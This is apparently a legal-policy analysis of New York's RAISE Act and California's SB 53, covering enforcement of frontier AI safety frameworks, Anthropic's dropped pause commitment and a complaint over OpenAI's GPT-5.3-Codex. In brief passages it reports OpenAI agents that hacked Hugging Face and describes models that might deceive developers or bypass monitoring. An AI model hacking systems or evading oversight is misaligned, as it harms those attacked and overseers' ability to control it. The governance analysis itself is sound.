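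New York's oversight office, DIGIT, gives the state a smaller advantage than it appears to, because it cannot fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. Section 1427, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), leaves that penalty to the attorney general, who has to sue for it. DIGIT can mainly provide evidence that a developer has broken a commitment to pause. The attorney general may have powers beyond those in the RAISE Act, because older New York statutes allow courts to stop illegal business conduct.

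### What developers must send to DIGIT

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027, to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). They register by filing the disclosure statement, and DIGIT must publish a list of those that have filed. A company on that list will struggle to argue that the framework duty never applied to it. SB 53 creates no such list, so outsiders in California may have to guess whether a private company's revenue has passed $500 million.

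Large developers also pay for the office. The department divides its costs of administering the act among them in pro rata shares. The act sets no maximum and doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue. If the office cost $12 million a year and eight developers paid equal shares, each would owe $1.5 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation. A developer owes its share however well it behaves, so the charge doesn't deter anyone from breaking a promise, but it lets the state hire expensive technical staff with the industry's money.

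Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, and members of the public can report them too. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, the office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

The summaries of risk from internal use are more relevant to a training pause. They matter because developers often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as Narayan explains in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). Most of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were instances of an unreleased research model.

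A developer only has to summarize "any assessment" it has made, though, so if it makes none, it has nothing to send. If its framework promised regular assessments, the missing summary would suggest that it had broken that promise. The act does not expressly let DIGIT demand the full assessment behind a summary. Developers may also try to report less often. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises companies to consider negotiating a schedule with fewer summaries. DIGIT would have good reason to refuse, because a developer that reported once a year could break a promise to stop a training run and finish the run before its next summary was due.

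When a report or summary suggests a violation, DIGIT must consider passing it to the attorney general "as appropriate", but doesn't have to pass it on. DIGIT reports to the superintendent of financial services (New York State Senate, *Definitions*, 2026, section 1420), whom the governor nominates, while voters elect the attorney general. A governor who wanted to avoid a fight with the industry could not forbid a lawsuit, but the governor's appointee could leave the attorney general without the confidential evidence for one.

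DIGIT may also send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that isn't limited to New York agencies. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. California could then learn of an incident from New York up to twelve days before its own reporting deadline. The exchange would help most with the internal-use summaries, since each state could check whether a developer had described the same risks in the same way to both.

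Of these reports, the public will see only an annual account of incidents, starting in January 2028. DIGIT must anonymize and aggregate this account, which will also recommend changes to the act.

### Whether registration works like a license

Licensing lets a regulator reject a company, impose conditions on it or suspend it later. DFS has such powers over banks, insurers and, since 2015, many cryptocurrency businesses. If it had them over AI developers, it could bar a company that broke a pause commitment from operating in New York, and a large developer would take that threat far more seriously than a fine.

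A developer must file a disclosure statement to operate in New York, but section 1428, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains no standard for approving a statement and no procedure for rejecting, suspending or revoking one. A developer meets the requirement if it files complete and truthful paperwork and pays its share, even if its model is dangerous.

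DIGIT might still make the form useful. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the developer must renew it after any material change to that information. If the form asked whether the developer's framework included a pause commitment, a developer that deleted the commitment would have to file again. A company could object that section 1428 lists what the statement must identify, and that the list covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The objection has some force, so DIGIT's request would be easier to defend if it were made through a separate rule.

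The fines for ignoring section 1428 are also small, at $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid assessment. The attorney general could perhaps ask a court to stop an unregistered developer from operating, but the developer could end the case by filing the form and paying what it owed.

### How far DIGIT's rules could go

Section 1429 lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". A second sentence, in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), adds that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would facilitate safety and transparency. A court would probably reject an argument by a developer that the office may consider such requirements but not adopt them, because the first sentence already gives DIGIT the power to adopt rules and this reading would make the second sentence pointless.

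The harder dispute would be over rules that control what a developer does instead of what it reports. All the examples in section 1429 concern information. Any additional requirement must also fit the act's underlying purpose, and both sides could cite the findings on that purpose in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", which favors the developers. The same sentence adds that collective safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, which DIGIT could cite to defend a stricter rule.

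New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, set limits on this kind of rulemaking in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987). The state's Public Health Council had restricted smoking in a wide range of indoor public places. It had a broad statutory power to make rules about public health, but the court struck the restrictions down because the council had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. The court relied on four circumstances:

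- The council had weighed health against economic and social interests, and had written exemptions for some businesses.
- It had written a complete set of rules without guidance from the legislature on the underlying policy.
- Legislators had considered some forty bills on the subject and had failed to agree.
- Writing the rules had required no special expertise in health.

The court treated these circumstances as decisive in combination, and later courts have applied them flexibly. Most of them would weigh against a rule requiring developers to pause. DIGIT would have to weigh catastrophic risk against the economic value of a release, and the act sets no level of acceptable risk. The legislative history would be worse for DIGIT than it was for the health council, because New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and then repealed it. Only expertise might favor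 DIGIT, since choosing a threshold for a biological-weapons capability is a technical task, but the office would need staff who could do it.

A more recent case shows how a court might uphold part of a rule and strike down the rest. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), the Court of Appeals considered limits that the state health department had placed on executive pay at health care providers receiving public money. It upheld the limit on how much public money a provider could spend on an executive's pay, but struck down a further limit that applied even when the extra pay came from private sources. The department could pursue the legislature's goal of spending public money properly, but could not add its own.

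DIGIT's possible rules would probably divide in a similar way, because the legislature's goal is plainly transparency, and a mandatory pause would serve a new goal.

| Possible rule | What it would do for a pause commitment | Likely legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| Define "in detail" | Make frameworks state who decides on a release and on what evidence | Strong, because it explains a term in the act |
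| Send DIGIT each revised framework on the day it takes effect | Tell the state immediately that a commitment has gone | Good, although a developer could point out that the act gives it 30 days to publish |
| Report any decision to continue training or release a model after it crosses a threshold in the framework | Reveal a broken training pause before the model comes out | Good, because it is a reporting requirement |
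| Give 90 days' notice before deleting a pause commitment | Keep the commitment in force for 90 days | Doubtful, because it controls when a company may change its policy |
| Pause when a model crosses a threshold set by DIGIT | Bind developers that never promised to pause | Weak under *Boreali* |

The rule on reporting decisions would add more than any other rule that DIGIT could probably defend in court. If DIGIT required a report within, say, three days of a decision to continue training, the attorney general could learn of a broken training pause while the run was still going. A developer that failed to send the report would probably also face the act's penalties, since section 1427 covers failure to transmit a document required "under this article".

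The 90-day notice rule would do even more, because it would prevent a company from deleting a commitment the day before a release. DIGIT could describe it as a publication requirement, but the act lets a developer publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, and requiring notice 90 days beforehand comes close to rewriting that provision. DIGIT would be safer asking the legislature for this change in its annual report.

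Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that the state could investigate a more ambitious safeguard, an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT could probably require a developer to report whether it can shut a model down. Requiring every developer to build that ability would be a substantive safety standard, and it would face much the same objection as a compulsory pause.

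The press had reported no proposed rule under section 1429 by early December 2026. New York agencies must ordinarily allow sixty days for public comment, so DIGIT could not finish an ordinary rule proposed in December before February. Unless DIGIT uses an emergency procedure, the framework duty will take effect without an official definition of "in detail".

### What DFS's cybersecurity record is worth

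In January 2026, the National Law Review cited DFS's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement as a difference between New York's approach and California's. That reputation comes from Part 500, a regulation in force since 2017. Part 500 resembles the framework duty in that each company designs its own security program based on its own risk assessment. It also sets minimum requirements, and each company must certify to DFS every year that it has complied or admit that it has not.

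DFS has penalized companies that certified compliance when they had not complied. In June 2022 the cruise operator Carnival and its subsidiaries agreed to pay $5 million after a series of security breaches. DFS found that they had not fully implemented multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and that their certifications were improper. That October the vision insurer EyeMed agreed to pay $4.5 million after a hacker got into an email account containing customers' data, and DFS again faulted the company's certifications. In November 2024 DFS and the attorney general jointly obtained $9.75 million from the car insurer GEICO over the theft of drivers' data.

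These sums are modest for a frontier developer, but each exceeds the RAISE Act's maximum for a single violation. The Carnival companies also gave up their licenses to sell insurance in New York. DFS imposed these terms through consent orders, which companies sign to settle investigations. A company that depends on DFS for a license has a strong reason to sign.

DIGIT has little of that leverage. The department applies Part 500 to businesses that operate under a license, registration or similar authorization under the Banking Law, the Insurance Law or the Financial Services Law. The RAISE Act is in the General Business Law, so registering with DIGIT does not subject an AI developer to Part 500. A technology group may own a payments company that the department licenses, but this gives the department authority over the payments company's cybersecurity, not over the group's decision to train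 a model.

The penalty powers don't carry over either. Section 408 of the Financial Services Law lets the superintendent impose fines for violations of that law and its regulations, and for fraud involving financial products. Violating an AI safety framework falls into neither category. DWT describes the amended RAISE Act as giving DFS broad rulemaking and enforcement authority, but the text makes only the rulemaking authority broad. The enforcement authority is limited to late or false filings and unpaid bills.

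DIGIT could, however, copy the annual certification through a rule requiring a senior executive to certify each year that the company had followed its framework, or to list the occasions on which it had not. This would be the kind of reporting requirement that section 1429 mentions. A developer that had secretly continued a forbidden training run would then have to admit the breach or make a false statement about its compliance, for which the attorney general could seek a separate penalty. Requiring an executive's signature would also make it harder for executives to leave the question of compliance to a junior employee.

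### Staff and inside information

Both offices are new and still small. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026. Spangler describes Gilman as a technology lawyer who had run compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, and teaches the subject at Fordham University's law school. That experience suits an office that has to collect filings and write rules. Judging whether a developer tested a model properly also requires people who have done such tests, and the leading developers pay them very well.

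Attorney General Letitia James announced the ASSET Unit (AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency) on November 17, 2026, about six weeks before the act's effective date. She put Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, in charge. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring when it was announced.

The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, but it has many other duties. *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that it will help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images made with AI. It will also supply technical expertise to other investigators and develop policy proposals. A broken pause commitment may have no victim when the attorney general has to decide whether to sue, so staff could easily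 be assigned instead to cases involving children or intimate images, which have identifiable victims who can complain and testify.

A specialist team still matters to a developer's lawyers. Without one, the attorney general would have to assemble experts after a suspected breach, while the company's experts already knew its framework in detail. A permanent unit can read each framework when it is published, keep the old versions and notice when a company removes a promise. This work needs no confidential information, and a few careful people could do it for the small number of companies involved.

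The unit will depend heavily on insiders to detect breaches that leave no public trace. In September 2026 the attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through the office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. The invitation extends to any worker with relevant inside knowledge, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). An engineer on a training run can therefore use the portal as readily as a safety team member, although SB 53's special protections might not cover that engineer in California.

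Anonymity only partly substitutes for protection against retaliation. If four people knew that a company had ignored a stopping rule, managers might soon work out who had reported it, and that employee would then have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law. An anonymous tip can also be hard to follow up if the sender doesn't answer questions. Even so, investigators would know which records to look for if the tip named the framework provision, the model and the date on which training should have stopped.

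### Older laws that allow injunctions

Investigators may be able to demand those records under Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which is much older than the RAISE Act and authorizes subpoenas. The section lets the attorney general go to court when a business engages in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. The court can order the business to stop the conduct and pay restitution and damages.

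Section 63(12) defines its conditions loosely. Conduct is repeated if it affects more than one person, and persistent if it continues. If a developer releases a model without the outside safety test that its framework requires, it violates the RAISE Act. The breach continues while the model stays available, and the model may have thousands of users, so the attorney general would have a good argument that section 63(12) applies. The office already reads its general powers broadly. FingerLakes1.com reports that state officials believe these powers can cover alleged violations of federal law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

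A developer would reply that the legislature chose civil penalties as the remedy for breaking a framework. Other articles of the General Business Law expressly provide further remedies. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 863* treats repeated violations of one article as persistent illegality under section 63(12), and its *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547* authorizes injunctions and the surrender of profits under another. The RAISE Act contains neither provision. Its June 2025 version allowed injunctions, but the legislature replaced that version.

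The act's text gives the attorney general the better answer. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) provides that the act's duties are cumulative with those in other laws and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Section 63(12) was an existing remedy when the legislature wrote that sentence. Removing an injunction clause from one statute doesn't repeal a power in another, especially when the new text preserves such powers. No court has ruled on the point because the RAISE Act is not yet in force.

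If section 63(12) does apply, the attorney general can win a permanent injunction without proving that the release would cause irreparable harm. The Court of Appeals decided this in *People v. Greenberg* (2016). The attorney general had sued Maurice Greenberg, the former chief executive of the insurer AIG, and a former colleague over sham transactions that made the company look financially healthier. The state wanted to bar both men from the securities industry and from running public companies. The court held that the state had to show a reasonable likelihood of continuing violations, judged from all the circumstances. The two men settled in February 2017, which left the ruling in place.

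That rule would help in a case about a pause commitment, because it would be very hard to prove irreparable harm from a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone. It is much easier to prove that a violation is likely to continue when the developer still offers the model and refuses to withdraw it.

Time would be a bigger obstacle. The lawsuit against Greenberg began in 2005 and lasted almost twelve years, while a frontier model can become outdated in months. Section 63(12) also lets the attorney general use a faster procedure, applying to a court on as little as five days' notice, but a complicated dispute about test results might still need a full trial. The state would probably have to seek a temporary order at the start, and a judge might hesitate to take a widely used model away from its customers before deciding the case.

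A developer could also respond to the lawsuit by amending its framework to remove the promise and publishing its reasons. Continuing to offer the model might then no longer be illegal, which would leave the court little to forbid, though the developer would remain liable for the days before the amendment. An injunction under section 63(12) could therefore force a developer to keep its promise or publicly delete it, but probably could not make it pause for as long as the promise required.

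Fraud is a separate ground under section 63(12), and the statute defines it to include a "false promise". That term would fit a pause commitment that a developer advertised but its managers never meant to keep. It fits much less well if the managers were sincere and later changed their minds, particularly if the developer had warned that its framework might change.

Section 349 of the General Business Law, which bans deceptive business practices, has similar limits but different penalties. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 350-D* sets a maximum of $5,000 per violation, far below the RAISE Act's $1 million. But if a court counted each deceived customer as a separate violation, a developer that misled 100,000 New York subscribers about its safety rules could in theory face up to $500 million. Even though a court could count the violations differently or impose far less, the RAISE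 Act's low maximum doesn't necessarily cap the penalties for a dishonest account of a framework. The attorney general can also seek an injunction under section 349. California's attorney general has general consumer-protection powers too, so not all of these remedies make New York stricter than California.

An amendment that took effect in February 2026 extended section 349 to unfair and abusive practices in cases brought by the attorney general. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. The attorney general could try to apply this test to the release of a dangerous model even after the developer had deleted its pause commitment, because the test, like the deployment ban that the legislature repealed, doesn't depend on what the developer promised. The state would still have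 to prove that injury was likely, which would be harder if rivals already offered similar models.

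## Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause training and publicly explained why. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act would allow it to make the same change in 2027. The laws' rules on changing a framework might not apply, because the promise was in a voluntary policy and Anthropic uses a different document to comply with the law.

### What the old policy promised

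Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, set capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training build a biological or nuclear weapon. A model that crossed this threshold needed safeguards called ASL-3, which protect against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it couldn't do that either, it explicitly promised to withdraw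 the model or delete the weights.

Under the promise to stop training, Anthropic would compare its next model, while still in training, with the one that had needed the stronger security. Anthropic wrote that if the new model was at least as capable, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". An enforcer could have checked much of this because the policy measured capability by effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. The main dispute would have been over whether Anthropic's security met the standard.

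The promise was narrower than its reputation. Anthropic could resume training once its security was good enough, even if its protections against misuse were unfinished. The chief executive and an internal Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were adequate. Although the commitment was known for applying regardless of what rivals did, Anthropic reserved the right in a footnote to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

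### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safety standards are now in the second category, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to the public depends on every developer, so if one pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic withdrew the commitment without having had to pause in this situation, which it acknowledged had "not yet arisen".

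The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added a duty to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also kept two promises to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if:

- it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained; or
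- it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with poor safeguards, where a unilateral pause would disadvantage Anthropic most. The old footnote only allowed Anthropic to treat this case as an exception.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and asks why any other developer should make a promise that Anthropic can't. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy. He concedes that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause on its own, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".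 *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research institute GovAI, begins with a negative view of the change but concludes that being honest about the company's constraints is better than making a promise it would not keep.

GovAI's conclusion is persuasive if nobody could have enforced the promise, but less so if a law could have, because a company might keep a burdensome promise when breaking it would hurt the company more. However, SB 53 and the RAISE Act hold each developer only to its own framework, so enforcing Anthropic's pause would have left its rivals free to continue. Anthropic's argument supports a common minimum standard, and the company writes that outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to apply its recommendations.

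### What later versions changed

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026 without restoring the old promise. In version 3.1, the company stated that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it, and described this as a clarification of something already true (Anthropic, 2026). The resulting wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in cases that its two remaining promises don't cover. An enforcer would struggle to prove a breach, because a company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it.

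The changes to the definition of "highly capable" may matter more. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. The July change log adds that the second test is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it wants to identify the start of runaway self-improvement but has found this hard to define.

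That reason is plausible, but the definition controls when the two promises to delay apply, so a company can postpone a pause by editing the definition without changing the promise. If those promises were in a legal framework, both states would require Anthropic to publish and justify the edit only if it was material, and neither act defines "material." New York's DIGIT could specify by rule that any change to the trigger for a pause is material.

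### Which document the law enforces

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It said the framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the scaling policy would remain voluntary, and it repeated this distinction in July 2026. In version 3.0 of the scaling policy, a footnote on the meaning of catastrophic risk also refers readers to "separate compliance frameworks" for laws such as SB 53.

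According to Anthropic's announcement, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It describes how Anthropic sorts models into tiers by capability, mitigates risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The announcement mentions no condition that would require a pause, although a summary might omit one. Neither state requires a framework to include such a condition, but Anthropic must follow any stopping rule its framework contains. If the framework contains only tests and safeguards, SB 53 did not clearly protect the pause commitment that Anthropic removed from its scaling policy.

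Keeping the scaling policy separate from the legal framework limits a company's exposure to fines. After the policy's first year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. If the policy had been a legal framework, though, each lapse could have been a violation. A company that faces fines for small failures will move its more ambitious promises, above all a pause commitment, to a document that carries no fines.

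An attorney general could argue that the scaling policy is binding despite the label "voluntary". Both acts define a framework by its function, and the policy plainly fits the definition. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". Anthropic would answer that the acts require one published framework, that it has published one, and that treating every other safety document as binding would punish companies for promising more than the law requires. Anthropic's reading is probably the better one, because the duty to comply refers to the framework that the developer publishes under the act. Either state could still argue for the other reading until a court rejects it.

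The legal effect of a pause commitment therefore depends first on where the company puts it.

| Where the promise appears | Must the developer keep it? | Must it publish and justify a change? | Does the ban on false statements apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework published to comply with the law | Yes, until it amends the framework | Yes, if the change is material | Yes |
| A separate voluntary policy | Probably not | Probably not, unless a court treats the policy as part of the framework | Yes |
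| A chief executive's essay | No | No | Yes, if the executive is speaking for the company |

### The February change under the laws of 2027

Suppose that the old promise was in Anthropic's legal framework, which is the assumption least favorable to the company, and that its board approved the new version on February 24, 2027. The analysis would run as follows in both states:

1. Until that day, Anthropic has to follow the old text. If no model in training has reached the point at which the text requires a pause, Anthropic has broken nothing.
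2. Deleting a pause commitment is clearly a material change, so Anthropic has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, by March 26.
3. The collective action argument would serve as the justification, since a candid competitive reason appears to be enough.
4. Training continues under the new text. When Anthropic releases the model, its transparency report has to describe the steps it took to meet the new framework, not the old one.

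A developer can therefore publish a new version of its safety framework, explain the change, and lawfully proceed. New York has the same rule, so its attorney general would have no violation to act on either. Only a minimum standard that developers couldn't remove by amending their own frameworks would prevent this.

The replacement text could be a bigger problem than the deletion in New York because of the state's "in detail" requirement. In version 3.0, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. If this sentence were in a New York framework, the attorney general could argue that Anthropic was admitting a breach of its duty to give detail. Anthropic could respond that honestly explaining what it has not yet decided counts as describing its practice in detail, and that the science is too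 immature for more. The policy's long account of its risk reports and reviewers would help Anthropic's case.

If a model had instead reached the old threshold on February 20, before the board acted, and Anthropic had kept training, the company would have violated its framework for four days. Both attorneys general could seek a penalty for that violation despite the later amendment. The amendment would still allow Anthropic to continue training from February 24.

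### Changing course before telling the public

If a developer takes the full 30 days to publish a change, the public will see an outdated commitment until then, and neither act specifies whether that commitment still binds the developer during that time.

Anthropic's own rules for publishing changes are stricter than the 30-day statutory deadline. In version 2.2 it promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect" and to record the differences in a change log. Version 3.0 also allows publication on the day a change takes effect. If a developer put such a rule in the framework required by law and then published three weeks after a change took effect, it would violate its framework despite meeting the statutory deadline. A developer that wants to keep the full 30 days therefore has a reason to leave the rule out.

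Published changes can go unnoticed. On March 31, 2025, Anthropic recorded in its change log that it would no longer promise to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one, and gave the reason that the old approach added unnecessary complexity. Yet when Claude Opus 4 came out that May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Both acts require a developer to publish a changed framework and its justification clearly and conspicuously, so a developer that put its only explanation at the back of a long document would risk a challenge.

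When it announced its compliance framework, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly later once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies". About two months later, it openly dropped its pause commitment, citing competition. That openness is consistent with the earlier statement, but if the pause commitment was only in Anthropic's voluntary policy, it resulted from the company's own rule on changes, not from SB 53.

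### Whether the old promise was misleading

The ban on false statements could reach the old promise even though it was in a voluntary policy.

An investigator could start with Karnofsky's account. He writes that by February 2026 he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began before version 2.2, which explicitly promised a pause, took effect. He also accepts that the policy gave many readers a mistaken impression of how binding it was. A statement can mislead even if each sentence is accurate, and few readers would have found the exception for rivals in the footnote.

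The defense looks stronger on these facts. A proposal from one employee, however senior, doesn't make the company's existing policy false, and that policy described how the board could change it. Anthropic could also rely on the ban's good-faith exemption. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when the company replaced the old wording, so the ban could not apply to what the company had published in 2023 or 2025.

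In 2027, timing would not protect a developer in this way. The promise would be hardest to defend if the company still presented it as current after the board had voted to drop it. If an executive told a reporter during that period that the company would pause at the threshold, the company could be in breach in both states. The months of drafting before a vote are less clear, and an investigator would want the drafts and board papers to determine when the company stopped intending to keep its promise.

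The ban doesn't penalize a sincere change of mind, and Anthropic had asked for a law with this emphasis. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its framework, so that enforcement would focus on "purposeful misconduct".

### The delay announced in November 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, according to the post's central paragraph, reproduced in *Amodei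 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

The delay went further than the scaling policy required. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead would be difficult to trigger. The delay is some evidence that a company may pause without a binding commitment, but weak evidence about a longer or more expensive pause, because Anthropic chose the length and remained free to end it.

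Neither law's framework duty makes the announcement binding. The essay is on Amodei's personal website, outside both the scaling policy and the compliance framework. The company could make the delay enforceable by adding one sentence to the compliance framework, such as "We will not begin pretraining our next model until we have met the following security standard."

The ban on false statements could still apply, since Amodei wrote as chief executive about the company's own decisions. Its effect differs across his three announcements. The claim that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining is a statement of fact that training schedules could confirm or refute. The promise of at least six weeks is a statement of intention, which was true if the company meant it on November 30. The possible extension in January is not a commitment, because it depends on whether the company is satisfied.

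If Anthropic quietly began pretraining in mid-December, it would violate no framework unless the compliance framework contained the same condition. If the promise had been sincere, the company would get into legal trouble only when it next spoke about the delay. If it told a customer on December 20 that the run was still on hold, California could treat that as a false statement about managing catastrophic risk. If it claimed in January to have waited the full six weeks, New York could act too, because the RAISE Act would be in force by then. The company's safest course under both laws would be to say nothing, although an attorney general could argue that leaving the essay uncorrected misled the public.

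A breach might also go unnoticed, because neither act requires a developer to report the start of a training run. Anthropic's internal channel for reporting noncompliance covers breaches of the scaling policy, which doesn't contain this promise. SB 53 could protect an employee on the safety team who reported a false public statement, but probably not one who reported only the early start. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Outsiders would see a release at once, but they would have to take the company's word that the filters had improved.

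Investors may have a stronger claim to honesty from the company than the public does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, so a false account of the delay could violate securities law. New York's 1921 Martin Act lets the attorney general sue over misleading statements to investors without proving an intent to deceive. The Act gives New York leverage that the RAISE Act does not over a promise made in an essay, but it too would require a misleading statement rather than just a broken promise.

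Amodei called for legislation in the same essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposed, which include independent testing, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and outside evaluators who work inside developers with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator could see whether a training run had started in December, which neither state's current reporting rules would reveal.

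## The complaint over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken California law by ignoring its own safety framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

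The two sides agreed on many of the facts and disagreed mainly over one framework clause that OpenAI itself called ambiguous. An attorney general who wants to penalize a company for breaking its framework must first prove what the framework means.

### The clause and its two readings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two ratings, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rates High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A table lists each capability, the danger it creates, and the safeguards OpenAI will require.

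For a High cybersecurity rating, the safeguards column requires protection against misuse by customers. It also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives its developer or evades its control. The disputed requirement therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, not its sale to the public.

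The safeguards column's only condition is a High rating. But the column on dangers describes a model that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which is the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. The Midas Project read the safeguards column on its own, so it took the High rating as enough to trigger the requirement. OpenAI also applied the autonomy condition from the column on dangers, and said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

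The watchdog's reading fits the rest of the document better, although OpenAI's is possible because the safeguards are meant to address the dangers listed beside them. In an appendix, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomy as one way to show that a model is safe from misalignment, with evaluations of long-range autonomy as the evidence. OpenAI would have had little reason to include this option if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy.

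Outside readers mostly sided with The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me." Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project's own account, that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The Midas Project was already in conflict with OpenAI. It had raised concerns about the company's restructuring, and its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had subpoenaed its communications, as The Decoder reported.

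### Caution about hacking, less about autonomy

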